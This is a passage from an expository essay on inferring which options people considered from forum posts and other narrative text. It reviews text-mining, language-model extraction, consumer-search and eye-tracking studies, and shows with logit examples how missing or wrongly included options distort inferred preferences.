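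Much of the difficulty was in merging different names for the same product. Netzer (2016), in slides also called *Mine Your Own Business*, lists some of the ways people refer to a Honda Civic, including "Civic", "H. Civic", "LE" and "Hondah Sivik". Numbers are even harder to interpret, since an Audi owner may write that "the 6 is better than the 4", and 1010 can be a New Balance shoe or a price in dollars. The program still found 88% of the mentions of car models, and 95% of the mentions it identified as models were correct. Brands were easier, at 98% on both measures.

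Raw counts of joint mentions mostly reflect popularity. The Civic and the Toyota Corolla appeared together 2,762 times, and the Civic and the Audi A6 only 252 times, but people write about Corollas a great deal anyway. The researchers therefore used a measure called lift, which compares the number of joint mentions with the number that chance would produce. If N is the number of messages, C(A) the number that mention A, and C(A, B) the number that mention both A and B, then

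lift(A, B) = P(A, B) / [P(A) × P(B)] = N × C(A, B) / [C(A) × C(B)].

Suppose a local forum has 10,000 messages, of which 400 mention Mill Street and 500 mention the station flat. If the two were unrelated, about 20 messages would mention both. If 60 do, the lift is 60/20, or 3.

Netzer and colleagues used these figures to draw a map of car brands that places brands people often mention together close to each other. The map correlated at 0.76 with one based on J.D. Power sales data, which show which brands people switch between when they trade in a car. Netzer's slides report similar results for survey data on the brands people considered, but give no figure. Three of the four other measures of association correlated with the trade-in data almost as well as lift, at between 0.71 and 0.75, but the fourth correlated at only 0.58.

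This is good evidence that forum talk reflects which brands compete, but much weaker evidence about what any one buyer weighed, as messages in Netzer's slides illustrate. In one, the writer says that Honda Accords and Toyota Camrys are nice sedans but hardly the best cars on the road. The program tags both models correctly, yet nothing in the message suggests that the writer was buying a car. In another, from a discussion of the Civic and the Corolla, the writer also mentions a Neon they had driven for about 130 miles and found very crudely built. A count of joint mentions links all three cars, although the writer seems to mention the Neon only to make the other two look good.

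A method can correctly identify which cars buyers tend to consider together and still misread most individual messages. Suppose that for every pair of cars, one in five of the messages that mention both comes from a person who weighed both. The message counts would then rank the pairs correctly by how often buyers weigh them together, but treating each message as a record of someone's consideration set would be wrong four times out of five. Trade-ins don't show which cars a buyer considered together either, because they link the car someone used to own with the one they bought next, and people can switch between brands without considering both on the same occasion.

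Forum enthusiasts may make this worse, because they post about cars far more often than they buy them. In Netzer's data, 10% of users wrote more than 80% of the content. The patterns from heavy and light users correlated at 0.79, so the two groups talked about cars in similar but not identical ways.

High lift can help reconstruct consideration sets. If people who discuss the station flat also tend to discuss Park Road, an analyst could start with a higher probability that the writer knew of both, but would still need evidence from the post itself.

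Attaching reasons to alternatives is harder than finding names, partly because software has to find both halves of a link before it can connect them. In the drug data, the program found 89% of the drugs and 74% of the side effects, but only 60% of the links between them. If it missed drugs and side effects independently, it would have found both halves of 66% of the links, so missed names would account for most of the missing links. Similarly, software that overlooks either an alternative ("the one by the station") or a reason ("noisy") can't connect the two.

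### Asking a language model for the options

Bhatia, van Baal and colleagues (2025), in *Computational analysis of 100 K choice dilemmas*, used GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI language model, for most of these steps. They took posts mainly from r/Advice, a Reddit forum where people ask for advice about personal problems, and also from four smaller forums about careers, friendship and relationships. They kept only posts from before 2023 that were 500 to 2,500 characters long.

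The researchers gave the model the title and text of each remaining post and asked whether the post described a choice between exactly two options. If it did, the model described each option in a short phrase. The researchers then asked the model for three benefits and three drawbacks of each option, making twelve short sentences per post. These posts and a survey yielded more than 100,000 dilemmas, with about 200,000 options and 1.2 million reasons.

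A second program compared the reasons with 207 attributes that psychologists and economists have studied, such as safety, money and a sense of belonging. As in the research on option generation, it represented sentences as lists of numbers. The closer a reason was to example sentences describing an attribute, the higher the option's score on that attribute. "The rent is lower" would give an option a high score on saving money, even though the sentence shares few words with the examples.

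This let the researchers study which considerations conflict in people's lives. Excluding dilemmas about sex and romance, the most common conflict was between family closeness and financial prudence.

They also tested whether the scores could predict choices. In two studies, 300 people each imagined facing eight of the dilemmas and rated how strongly they preferred one option to the other. A simple model gave each person a weight for each kind of attribute and added up the weighted scores. It explained 24% of the variation in a person's ratings in the first study and nearly the same in the second. Models that used the raw text of the posts or random attributes explained 14%. Random attributes did that well only because eight ratings per person are easy to fit by chance, so the meaningful result is the ten-point improvement over them.

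In two more studies, 302 people each wrote down their thoughts while deciding on one dilemma. Their thoughts resembled the reasons the model had extracted for that dilemma more than those it had extracted for other dilemmas. The balance of costs and benefits in these thoughts also predicted preferences. It explained 42% of the variation in one study and 32% in the other when participants coded their own thoughts, and 34% and 17% when a language model coded them.

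These results are encouraging for the reasons, but they can't show whether the list of options was complete, because the participants were readers who were given a dilemma with two options. The person who wrote the post might have had a third in mind.

The writers on r/Advice were asking for help with a choice, so their accounts avoid the distortions of hindsight. But the pipeline never labels an option as chosen or rejected, so the records lack the choices an economist would use to infer the writers' preferences.

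Some of those writers may have made up their minds and wanted only approval. Bhatia and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the forum's rules forbid posts that seek validation and that anonymous posters have little reason to mislead people whose advice they want. That seems a fair answer to the worry about deliberate deception, but a poster could still leave out the sensible option because they have privately ruled it out.

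### What the accuracy figures cover

To check the model's output, the researchers showed 49 people five dilemmas each, drawn from a random sample of 100. For each dilemma, the raters marked the description of the two options and each of the 12 costs and benefits as accurate or inaccurate. By majority verdict, 95.51% of the option descriptions and 90.29% of the costs and benefits were accurate.

Each output received only 2.45 judgements on average, and the researchers excluded any on which the raters split evenly. If each dilemma supplied one verdict on its options, 95.51% would correspond to 85 out of 89, with the other 11 of the 100 dilemmas presumably excluded because of ties. Counting all 11 as failures would lower the figure to 85%, which is still respectable for an old model.

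A more serious limitation is that the raters judged what the model had written and didn't count what it had missed. Suppose 100 posts each name three options, and the model overlooks one option in every post, treats each post as a two-way choice, and describes the remaining two options perfectly. All 200 of its options are accurate, but it has missed 100 of the 300 in the text. A careful rater might object that a description left something out, but the published figures don't separate that complaint from any other. The sample also contained only posts that had passed the filter, so it can't show how many two-option posts the model wrongly rejected.

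The fixed number of reasons creates a different problem. The post about Mill Street gives one point for the station flat and one against it. A model that has to produce three of each will need to add some, such as "close to public transport". A rater could easily accept this as accurate because it is probably true of a flat by a station, even though the writer never mentioned transport and may not have cared about it. Raters judged the first reason in each set to be accurate more often than the second and third, although all three were above 85%. This pattern would be expected if the model sometimes added reasons just to reach three, but the later reasons may simply have been harder to find.

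The check on the second program was easier to pass. For each attribute, the researchers took one of the 20 reasons in the whole dataset that the program had scored as most similar to it and one of the 20 least similar, then asked people which better reflected the attribute. People agreed with the program for 98.53% of the attributes. This shows that the program can tell clear cases apart, but the check didn't test how well it handles middling ones.

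### Why only two options?

If the writer had asked r/Advice, "Should we take Mill Street or the flat by the station?", the post would have passed the filter. The model should have rejected it if they had added "or just stay where we are?" Since every entry has two options by design, the dataset can't be used to measure how many options people weigh.

Bhatia and colleagues compared the Reddit posts with a survey of 497 Americans, matched to the national population by age, sex and ethnicity. Each person described three important dilemmas from their own life, for a total of 1,491. Attributes that were prominent in the Reddit posts were usually prominent in the survey dilemmas too, with a correlation of 0.90. This is strong evidence that r/Advice covers the kinds of concern that matter to people in general.

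The researchers asked survey participants for choices between two options, so the responses are not evidence that important dilemmas usually have two options. The paper's discussion describes the survey dilemmas as unrestricted, which is true of their subject matter but not of the number of options.

Bhatia and colleagues give three reasons why the restriction to two options is not a major concern. The final choice between the two best options usually matters most, and it resembles many real-life decisions. Some theorists also think that people compare three or more options two at a time. Finally, researchers could easily extend the method to longer lists.

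The first reason works well for a study of how people trade one goal against another, but less well for reconstructing a consideration set, because the options people dropped earlier are also evidence about their tastes. The theory about pairs doesn't help much either, because three flats make three pairs to compare, and leaving out one flat removes two of them.

The claim that the method could handle more than two options seems right, because only the instructions to the model set that limit. But without a fixed number, the model would also have to determine how many options there are. The researchers never had to measure how well it does that, because they fixed the number at two.

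### Options a model can think of

A language model can also list options that nobody has mentioned. Kostiuk, Seyfried and Reed (2025), in *Automating Alternative Generation in Decision-Making*, defined a formal task, again using r/Advice, in which a model reads the title and text of a post and lists as many relevant actions as it can. They wanted to help people who are stuck, much as a group of friends might by brainstorming.

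To build a list for comparison, two annotators read 3,828 comments on 106 posts and wrote down each separate action that commenters had suggested. Posts had 14 suggestions on average, ranging from 4 to 44. The researchers then tested three small models, each with eight or nine billion parameters. The models' lists contained between 1.6% and 4.3% of the commenters' suggestions, depending on the model and how many worked examples it received.

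For a post with 14 suggestions, that is at most about 0.6 matches. On the same post, the models would produce roughly 16 to 22 actions that no commenter suggested. The researchers call this creativity. Annotators reviewed a sample of 327 of the models' actions and found most of them useful.

The overlap is so low partly because the matching rules were strict. In an example from the paper, an office worker has eaten a colleague's cookie by mistake. Telling the colleague counts as one action, and telling both the colleague and human resources counts as another. Adding a condition, such as "if you value the friendship", also makes a new action. Even people often disagreed under these rules. When both annotators read the comments on the same 15 posts, an average of 36% of the actions they listed appeared on only one list.

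The suggestions came from commenters, so none of this measures which options the writer of a post had been weighing. Kostiuk and colleagues also recorded the actions that the writers of 75 posts had taken or promised to take, and the models' lists included between 2% and 6.5% of those actions. But these may not be options the writers were already considering either, since a writer who replies "good idea, I'll do that" has probably just heard of the option.

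A model asked what the writer of the Mill Street post could have done might suggest earplugs, a flatshare, secondary glazing or haggling over the rent. That list could be valuable to someone who still has to choose, but in an analysis it belongs with the feasible set, as does an annotator's list of what the writer "could have done".

The request "List the options in this decision" can lead a model to mix options the writer named with others that seem sensible, without marking which are which. It is safer to ask the model first to copy out the words that name each option, and then, in a separate request, to suggest others. The analyst keeps these suggestions on a separate list and gives each a probability based on factors such as typical set sizes and the writer's circumstances.

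GPT-3.5-turbo and the three small models are weak by the standards of late 2026, and newer models would probably make fewer mistakes with names and reasons. Even with better models, the options the writer mentioned and those the model added still need separate lists. As models get better at generating options, their additions become more plausible, so an analyst is less likely to notice that the writer never mentioned them.

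### When the software misses a name

Park Road could be missing from an extracted list because the writer didn't name it or because the software overlooked the name. In the earlier calculations, m was the mention rate and f was the rate at which people name options they did not consider. If the software finds a share r of all mentions, m becomes r × m and f becomes r × f in those calculations.

The table uses the earlier guesses for these rates and a 60% starting probability that the writer considered Park Road. It also uses the share of car models that Netzer's program found, which was 88%.

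| Text | Mention rate | Probability considered, if the text doesn't name it | Probability considered, if the extracted list doesn't include it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum post explaining the move | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Long guide comparing local flats | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| Reply to "Which flats did you look at?" | 0.90 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

The software's mistakes hardly matter for an ordinary forum post, because the writer's not mentioning an option was already weak evidence. They matter much more for a direct reply, where the probability nearly doubles. An analyst with time to check only some texts by hand should therefore start with the most thorough ones.

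## How can a reconstructed set be checked?

Anyone can check whether software has found the flats mentioned in the post by reading it. A reconstructed set also contains guesses about options the post leaves out, and checking those guesses requires a separate record of what the writer considered.

### Scoring a set

Suppose the writer kept such a record, which shows that they weighed Mill Street, the station flat and staying put. An analyst with only the post arrived at Mill Street, the station flat and Park Road. *Precision* is the share of the reconstructed set that the person really considered. *Recall* is the share of the options they considered that the reconstructed set contains. If R is the reconstructed set and T is the true consideration set,

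precision = |R ∩ T| / |R| and recall = |R ∩ T| / |T|,

where R ∩ T contains the options that are in both sets and the bars mean "the number of options in". Here both scores are two thirds. Park Road is a false inclusion, which lowers precision, and staying put is a false exclusion, which lowers recall.

These scores overstate the analyst's success, because they give credit for including Mill Street, the flat the writer took and so obviously considered. Excluding it lowers both scores to a half. Excluding the station flat too, since the post names it, lowers both to zero, because the analyst's only real guess was wrong and they missed the only option left to find. A fair test should therefore score the unmentioned options separately.

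The share of all options that the analyst classified correctly is even more misleading. If 30 flats met the writer's needs and the writer weighed four, an analyst who lists only one of those four, Mill Street, classifies 27 of the 30 correctly, or 90%, but has a recall of one quarter.

An analyst may also give a probability instead of a yes or no, such as the 53% for Park Road. Checking such a figure takes many cases. If the analyst gives 53% to each of 100 options, people should turn out to have considered about 53 of them. Giving every option the average rate would also pass this test, but it wouldn't distinguish the options people considered from the rest. A common remedy is to average (p − x)² over all the options, where p is the probability and x is 1 if the person considered the option and 0 if not, so lower is better. When people considered half the options, answering 50% every time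 scores 0.25, while giving 90% to the right half and 10% to the rest scores 0.01.

### Why agreement between annotators isn't enough

Researchers without a record of the actual set often ask two people to annotate the same text and report how often they agree. This works reasonably well for the mentioned set, because the answer is in the text. For the consideration set, both annotators might leave out staying put because the post never mentions it, so they would agree perfectly but both be wrong. They read the same sentences and probably have similar ideas about how people look for flats, so they are likely to make the same mistakes.

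Disagreement between annotators is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum error rate. If two annotators give different yes-or-no answers for 20% of the options, one of them is wrong each time, so their average error rate is at least 10%. Even perfect agreement doesn't limit how high the error rate could be, since both annotators could make the same mistakes. The accuracy figures from Bhatia and colleagues have a similar limitation because their raters could judge only from the posts.

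### Possible standards of truth

| Record | Counts an option as considered if the person | Can miss | Can wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| List made at the time of choice | says they considered it | options they dismissed and forgot | options they feel they ought to have considered |
| Search or click log | opened its page | options they already knew or heard about from a friend | pages they opened for another reason |
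| Eye tracking | looked at it | options that weren't on the screen | options they saw but didn't weigh |
| Thinking aloud | mentioned it while deciding | ideas that passed too quickly to put into words | options they mentioned only to keep talking |
| Controlled display | had it on their screen | options they remembered from elsewhere | options they ignored |
| Awareness survey | says they know of it | options they had forgotten when asked | options they know but never think of choosing |

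The score can depend on which record the analyst's set is checked against. Suppose the writer's browser history shows that they opened the listings for Mill Street, the station flat and Park Road, but closed Park Road after two seconds without reading it. Staying put has no listing, so it doesn't appear in the history. The analyst's set has perfect precision and recall against the browser history, but it scored only two thirds against the writer's own record.

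Awareness surveys tend to produce the largest sets. *Empirical Search and Consideration Sets* (Honka, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest, 2019) describes a breakfast cereal study in which Roberts and Lattin found a median set of 14 brands, while most published sets contain three to five. Roberts and Lattin explained the larger size by noting that they had equated consideration with awareness and had prompted people with brand names.

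Awareness is more useful for ruling options out, since nobody can consider a brand they have never heard of. In *Choice Set Heterogeneity and the Role of Advertising*, Draganska and Klapper (2011) combined a survey of which brands people knew with sales and advertising data, so that their model didn't assume everyone was choosing from every brand. They found that advertising made people more likely both to know a brand and to prefer it. Without the survey, a researcher could easily confuse those two effects.

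### What browsing logs record

De los Santos, Hortaçsu and Wildenbeest (2009), in *Testing Models of Consumer Search*, used web traffic that the market research firm ComScore had recorded from 100,000 people in 2002 and about 52,000 in 2004. On average, buyers had visited about 1.3 online bookshops in the seven days before they bought a book. This figure may be slightly too low, because the researchers grouped the smaller shops into two categories and counted each category as one shop.

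The researchers acknowledge that they had no evidence to guide their choice of seven days. If someone looked up one book and then bought another, the data link the first search to the second book. Only about 13% of bookshop visits fell within the week before a purchase, so people evidently visit these sites for many other reasons, and some visits within that week were probably unrelated to the purchase too. The log also leaves out any price the buyer remembered from the month before.

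Unlike most lists, a log preserves the order of events, so researchers can use it to test theories of how people form consideration sets. If bookshops differ only in price, someone who checks them one at a time and stops at the first acceptable price will buy from the last shop they visit, unless they run out of shops. In the study by De los Santos and colleagues (2012), about a third of consumers went back to a shop they had visited earlier, according to Honka and colleagues' review. People who check shops one at a time might also go back if they prefer some shops to others, but the researchers also found no sign that a low price made people more likely to stop looking. They concluded that a model in which people decide in advance how many shops to check describes the behaviour better.

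That is useful evidence about how people search. But it comes from comparing the log with theories of search rather than with buyers' own accounts, so it can't show that visiting a shop means considering it.

### Inferred sets against stated sets

In *Retrieving Unobserved Consideration Sets from Household Panel Data* (2005), van Nierop, Paap and colleagues tested whether they could use a model to infer what people had considered from what they chose. Students at an American university chose a laundry detergent from a picture of a supermarket shelf once a week for ten weeks, and 55 of them finished. They also used 100-point sliders to rate whether they had seriously considered each brand and whether it was acceptable to them. The researchers averaged the two ratings and counted a brand as considered if the average was above the midpoint.

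They then fitted a model to 416 of the choices without using the ratings. The model inferred each consideration set from the student's choices, the shelf space each brand had and whether the shop had put it on special display. For six brands, the results were:

| | Student's ratings: considered | Student's ratings: not considered |
|---|---|---|
| Model: considered | 589 | 266 |
| Model: not considered | 272 | 1,369 |

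The model matched the ratings in 78% of cases, and the researchers concluded that choices alone can reliably reveal consideration sets. Precision was 69% and recall was 68%.

However, the model assumes that students considered whatever they bought, which accounts for 416 of the 855 brands it included. If the students' ratings always agreed with that assumption, the model was right about only 173 of the other 439, a precision of 39%. Guessing would have achieved about 21%, the share of unpurchased brands that students considered. Recall for unpurchased brands is also 39%. On the same assumption, listing only the purchased brand each time would have been right in 82% of cases, more often than the model was. Some students may have rated a brand they bought below the midpoint, which would make the comparison more favorable to the model.

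The model also learned from about ten choices per student, while the post about Mill Street describes only one. On this evidence, choices alone are a weak basis for inferring which unchosen options a particular person weighed.

The students' ratings aren't a perfect standard either. A student could find a detergent acceptable without having thought about it that week, and the acceptability question would make that brand more likely to be counted as considered.

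### Stated sets against eye movements

In *Seen but not considered?*, Edenbrandt, Lagerkvist and colleagues (2022) compared what people said they had considered with where they had looked. In a Danish laboratory, 104 people made 40 choices among nine kinds of minced meat while a camera tracked their eyes. They overlooked only 3.6% of the products on the screen, so counting every product they looked at as considered would have excluded almost nothing. The researchers therefore also measured the share of time people spent looking at each product and how late in the decision they last looked at it.

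After all 40 choices, participants rated how often they had seriously considered each meat, from "never" to "always". The researchers counted a meat as considered unless the participant answered "never". 53% of participants said they had considered the mixture of beef and soy, while all but one had considered beef.

People's reports of what they had considered agreed poorly with their eye movements. People who said they had never considered veal fixed their eyes on it 7.8 times on average, compared with 6.7 times for people who said they had. The pattern was similar for pork and for beef with soy, but reversed for chicken. The two groups showed few clear differences in how long or how late they looked.

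Edenbrandt and colleagues suggest that when people say they never considered a product, they may partly mean that they didn't like it. Someone who studies the pork and decides against it has considered it, so leaving it out of their consideration set would be a false exclusion. There are other possible explanations. Participants had to summarise 40 decisions from memory, and people may look longer at unfamiliar products, such as the soy mixtures, which Danish shops didn't sell at the time. Eye movements also don't directly show what someone is thinking.

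Asking people after every choice would have relied less on their memory, but the researchers worried that it would change where people looked next. Similarly, a flat hunter who has to list their options every evening might start to look for more of them.

### Controlling what people see

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by deciding which options people see. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021), in *What do Consumers Consider Before they Choose?*, had 149 Yale students make 50 choices each among items from the university bookshop. For every choice, a computer displayed some of ten items, usually two to seven, and was more likely to display an item when its price was higher. Students had to spend at least ten seconds looking at the screen. At the end, they received one of the items they had chosen, plus whatever was left of $25 after paying for it.

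The researchers treated the displayed items as the consideration set and tested whether a model could recover the display rules from the choices alone. It did so fairly well. The true effect of price on an item's chance of appearing was 0.15 on the model's scale, and two estimation methods gave 0.137 and 0.133. These estimates describe the average pattern over 7,450 choices and don't show what a particular student saw on a particular occasion.

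A student might also glance at seven items and consider only two, so the display gives only an upper limit on what they considered. But it shows which items the student could not have picked on that occasion. A test of narrative text needs this kind of evidence because it is otherwise very hard to prove that a writer hadn't considered something.

Students had to choose an item, and participants in the meat experiment had to choose a meat, so neither experiment can show how well a method recovers an option like staying put.

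### A test for narrative text

An experiment on narrative text could combine a controlled display with a writing task. Participants might choose a weekend stay from the researchers' website or keep the money instead, and some would actually receive their choice. The website would hide some listings at random and record which pages people opened. After they had chosen, it would show them a few of the hidden listings, much as someone might find a better flat just after moving.

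| Type of option | How researchers identify it | What they learn from how often people name it |
|---|---|---|
| Serious rival | the participant says they nearly chose it | the mention rate for options people weighed carefully |
| Quick rejection | the participant says they ruled it out at once | the mention rate for options people dismissed |
| Keeping the money | always available, and the participant says they thought about it | the mention rate for doing nothing |
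| Late discovery | the website showed it only after the choice | how often people name options they had not considered |

To sort options into these types, the researchers would question participants right after the choice. Answering might help participants remember the options and make them more likely to write about them later, so a random half should skip the questions. If the two halves name options at different rates in their accounts, the questions are affecting what participants write.

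Participants would then write about the choice in their own words that evening, a week later or three months later, with the delay assigned at random. Each person should write only once, because a first account would refresh their memory for a second. The researchers could ask some participants to explain their choice and others to describe everything they had looked at. Annotators who hadn't seen the website's records would mark which options each text named.

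If people considered n options of one type and named a share m of them, the 95% margin of error for the mention rate is roughly

±1.96 × √(m(1 − m) / n).

Measuring a mention rate of 30% to within five percentage points therefore requires about 323 options. If each participant supplied one option of every type, testing three delays would require about 970 people who had answered the questions, and adding a second writing task would double that. Some people would have no serious rival to report, so the study would need more participants.

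The researchers could then use the rates from half of these participants to reconstruct the other half's consideration sets from their texts. They should compare the results with a simple rule that includes only the options a text names. If the reconstructions are no more accurate than the rule, the analyst's guesses about unmentioned options aren't improving them.

Mention rates from such an experiment might not apply to forums, where people write to complain, boast or get advice. Researchers could instead recruit people who are about to move, log their searches with permission, ask them to note each evening which options they are weighing, and later collect whatever they choose to post. This would produce far fewer texts, and keeping notes might make people more methodical than usual. However, the notes could include the option of staying put.

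## How does a wrong set of options distort the preferences inferred?

A single mistake in a reconstructed choice set can reverse the preferences inferred from it, even though a set with several mistakes can still give roughly the right ones. Applying the logit model to the three flats shows how this happens.

Suppose that many people were looking for a flat that week, and that each took Mill Street, the station flat or Park Road. The utility of a flat is

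V = −β × rent + γ × quiet,

where rent is in hundreds of pounds a month, and quiet is 1 for a quiet flat and 0 for a noisy one. So β measures how much people dislike paying rent and γ how much they like quiet. Let the true values be β = 1 and γ = 3. Quiet is then worth γ/β = 3, or £300 a month, which is more than in the earlier examples. The analyst knows the rents, the noise levels and the share of people who took each flat, and wants to find β and γ.

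### Treating an overlooked flat as a rejected one

Suppose only half of these people noticed Park Road. Among those who missed it, the probability of taking Mill Street is exp(−6) / [exp(−6) + exp(−7.5)], or 0.818. Among those who noticed it, the denominator also includes exp(−5), and the probability falls to 0.254. Mill Street's overall share is the average of these two probabilities.

| Flat | Utility | Share among people who missed Park Road | Share among people who noticed it | Overall share |
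|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | −9 + 3 = −6 | 0.818 | 0.254 | 0.536 |
| By the station | −7.5 | 0.182 | 0.057 | 0.120 |
| Park Road | −8 + 3 = −5 | 0 | 0.690 | 0.345 |

Now an analyst sees the last column and assumes that everyone chose from all three flats. In a logit model, the logarithm of the ratio between two shares (the log odds) equals the difference between the two utilities. Mill Street and Park Road are both quiet, so γ cancels out and only the £100 difference in rent remains:

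ln(0.536 / 0.345) = −9β + 8β = −β, so β ≈ −0.44.

Comparing Mill Street with the station flat then gives γ:

ln(0.536 / 0.120) = (−9β + γ) + 7.5β = γ − 1.5β ≈ 1.50, so γ ≈ 1.50 + 1.5 × (−0.44) = 0.84.

A negative β means that people prefer higher rent. Taken literally, these estimates imply that a £191 rent increase would fully make up for losing a quiet flat.

The analyst correctly infers the difference in utility between Mill Street and the station flat. The true difference is 1.5, and the shares also give 1.5, because Park Road takes people from both flats in proportion. The mistake comes from comparing Mill Street with Park Road. More people took Mill Street, although Park Road was just as quiet and cheaper, so the analyst concludes that they preferred the higher rent. This also distorts the estimate for quiet, because the analyst needs β to work out how much of the 1.5 is due to quiet.

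The error can't be detected from the fit either, because with two unknowns and two independent ratios, the wrong values of β and γ reproduce all three shares exactly.

The estimates also go wrong when most people notice Park Road:

| Share who noticed Park Road | Inferred β | Inferred γ | Apparent value of quiet per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | 3.00 | £300 |
| 90% | 0.69 | 2.54 | £366 |
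| 70% | 0.13 | 1.70 | £1,282 |
| 50% | −0.44 | 0.84 | meaningless, since β is negative |

The sign of β changes when about 65% of people notice the flat. Just above that point, people seem to care very little about rent, so quiet seems very valuable. An analyst might doubt a figure of £1,282 but would have little reason to doubt £366.

### Why attractive options do the most damage

*A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set heterogeneity* (Crawford, Griffith and Iaria, 2020) gives a general account of this error. If someone who missed Park Road had seen all three flats, they would have taken one of the two they did see with probability π = 0.254 + 0.057 = 0.31. Their true probability of taking Mill Street is therefore 0.254 / 0.31, or about 0.82, but the analyst's formula gives 0.254. For everyone who missed Park Road, the formula omits the term −ln(π) from the log probability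 of their choice. The more they would have liked Park Road, the smaller π is and the larger the missing term.

If a share s of people noticed Park Road, the analyst overstates the log odds of Mill Street against Park Road by

ln[1 + (1 − s) / (sπ)].

With s = 0.5 and π = 0.31, the error is 1.44, which turns the true log odds of −1 into 0.44.

If Park Road had cost £1,000, fewer people would have wanted it, so π would be 0.77 and the error 0.83. The error would also have the opposite effect on β, which would come out at 1.83 because people would seem to be avoiding an expensive flat that half of them had never seen. Quiet would then appear to be worth £232 a month. False inclusion makes people seem to dislike whatever the overlooked options had in common. If the options people miss are mostly cheap, people will seem not to mind high prices.

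A more flexible model doesn't necessarily remove the bias. In simulations by Crawford and colleagues, the estimates were still biased when the model gave each option its own constant and let tastes vary between people.

### When it is safe to leave options out

False exclusion, or leaving out options the chooser actually had, can be harmless. In *Modeling the Choice of Residential Location* (1978), McFadden considered households choosing among too many homes for a researcher to collect data on them all. He showed that a researcher can estimate a logit model from a small part of each household's choice set, provided they select that part in a suitable way or correct for how they selected it.

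The argument uses Bayes' rule. Let C be the full choice set and D the smaller set used in the analysis. Let q(D | i) be the probability that the analyst ends up with D if the person took option i. Given D, the probability that the person took i is

P(i | D) = q(D | i) P(i | C) / Σ q(D | j) P(j | C), where the sum runs over every option j in D.

In a logit model, every P(j | C) has the same sum underneath, so that sum cancels out. This leaves

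P(i | D) = exp[V(i) + ln q(D | i)] / Σ exp[V(j) + ln q(D | j)].

The options outside D drop out, leaving an ordinary logit model with a correction, ln q(D | j), added to each option's utility. If q is the same for every option in D, the correction cancels too, and the analyst can ignore the missing options. McFadden called this the uniform conditioning property.

Suppose a researcher knows that someone chose from 30 flats, and analyses the chosen flat together with one of the other 29, picked at random. The chance of ending up with this pair was 1 in 29 whichever of the two flats the person took, so the researcher doesn't need to correct for the random sampling.

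Now suppose there are 10 flats in the centre and 40 in the suburbs, and the researcher pairs the chosen flat with a random one from the other area. The chance of getting a particular pair is 1 in 40 if the person chose the central flat and 1 in 10 if they chose the suburban one. Without a correction, the model will overstate the utility of suburban flats relative to central ones by ln(4), or about 1.39. McFadden notes that a separate constant for each area could absorb this error, but the researcher must then not interpret the constants as tastes.

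The condition is easy to overlook. Crawford and colleagues said in their survey that an analyst could estimate preferences from any subset of a person's true choice set. Guevara (2022) pointed out in *A Note on A survey of preference estimation with unobserved choice set* that this is generally wrong without the correction. The disagreement was about lists built from people's own past choices.

Crawford, Griffith and Iaria (2022), in *Correction for Craword, Griffith and Iaria (2021)*, accepted the point and gave a simple example. Someone buys product 1 on one occasion and product 2 on the next. The analyst assumes both products were available both times, so the person could have bought product 1 twice. But if they had, product 2 would never have appeared on the analyst's list, so q is 1 for the purchases the person made and 0 for buying product 1 twice. Crawford and colleagues say their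 simulations and their study of chocolate purchases were hardly affected, though they don't claim this will always be true.

### Why the options people mention aren't a fair sample

In McFadden's setup, the researcher knows q because they decide which options to leave out. In a narrative, the writer makes that decision, and the options they mention can depend on the one they chose.

Suppose 1,000 writers weighed only Mill Street and the station flat. About 818 take Mill Street and 182 take the station flat, so the log odds are ln(818 / 182) = 1.50, which is correct. Those who took Mill Street have a higher rent to explain, so 80% of them mention the cheaper flat by the station. Those who took the station flat can just say it was cheap, and only 40% of them mention Mill Street. An analyst who keeps only the accounts that name both flats has a different sample:

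| Flat taken | Writers | Share who name the other flat | Accounts that name both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mill Street | 818 | 80% | 654 |
| By the station | 182 | 40% | 73 |

The log odds are now ln(654 / 73) = 2.19, which is too high by ln(0.8 / 0.4) = ln(2), or 0.69. Since the log odds equal γ − 1.5β, an analyst who already knew that β was 1 would estimate γ at 3.69 and value quiet at £369 a month instead of £300.

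Keeping the other accounts doesn't help, because a mentioned set that contains only the chosen flat reveals nothing about the writer's tastes.

The error comes entirely from the ratio between the two mention rates. If both groups named the other flat only 8% of the time, the analyst would have far fewer accounts, but the log odds would still be about 1.50. An analyst who knew the rates could remove the error by adding ln(0.8) to the utility of Mill Street and ln(0.4) to that of the station flat, as in McFadden's formula.

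The error can also go the other way. Suppose another group of writers weighed only Mill Street and Park Road. Those who took Mill Street may prefer not to mention that Park Road was cheaper and just as quiet, so suppose only 20% of them mention Park Road, while 80% of those who took Park Road mention Mill Street. Among the accounts that mention both flats, the log odds of Mill Street against Park Road fall from −1 to −2.39, and people seem to dislike rent more than twice as much as they do.

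These mention rates are invented, and nobody seems to have measured how real ones vary with the option chosen. They probably do vary, because people who explain a choice tend to mention the options that make it look sensible.

### Options that resemble each other

McFadden's result also depends on the logit model's assumption that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever other options are available. This is often unrealistic when some options are very similar.

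Suppose the building by the station has two identical flats to let, one upstairs and one downstairs, and people like the flat on Mill Street exactly as much as either of them. A logit model predicts that a third of people will take each flat. But people will probably choose between Mill Street and the building by the station first, and only then pick a floor. In that case, half will take the Mill Street flat and a quarter will take each flat by the station.

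McFadden proposed a model that covers both cases. If option 1 is Mill Street and options 2 and 3 are the similar flats,

P(1) = exp(V(1)) / {exp(V(1)) + [exp(V(2) / (1 − σ)) + exp(V(3) / (1 − σ))]^(1 − σ)},

where σ measures how alike people find options 2 and 3. When σ is 0, this is the ordinary logit model. As σ approaches 1, people treat two equally good flats as a single option.

With equal utilities, the odds of choosing Mill Street over the downstairs flat are 2^σ to 1. Suppose an analyst leaves out the upstairs flat and drops everyone who took it. If σ is close to 1, the remaining people choose Mill Street over the downstairs flat by nearly two to one, and the analyst concludes that people prefer Mill Street, although they like the two equally. This error, too, is close to ln(2), and it arises even if every writer names the other two flats.

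The problem is likely to be common with homes because, as Guevara and Ben-Akiva point out, nearby homes tend to share features that the researcher hasn't recorded. They extended McFadden's result to models that allow for this.

Narrative text may make this distortion worse. A writer who looked at two similar flats has little reason to describe both, and might write only that "the one by the station was noisy". The missing options may therefore often be close substitutes for the ones named, and these are the hardest to omit without distorting the inferred preferences.

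### Which error is worse?

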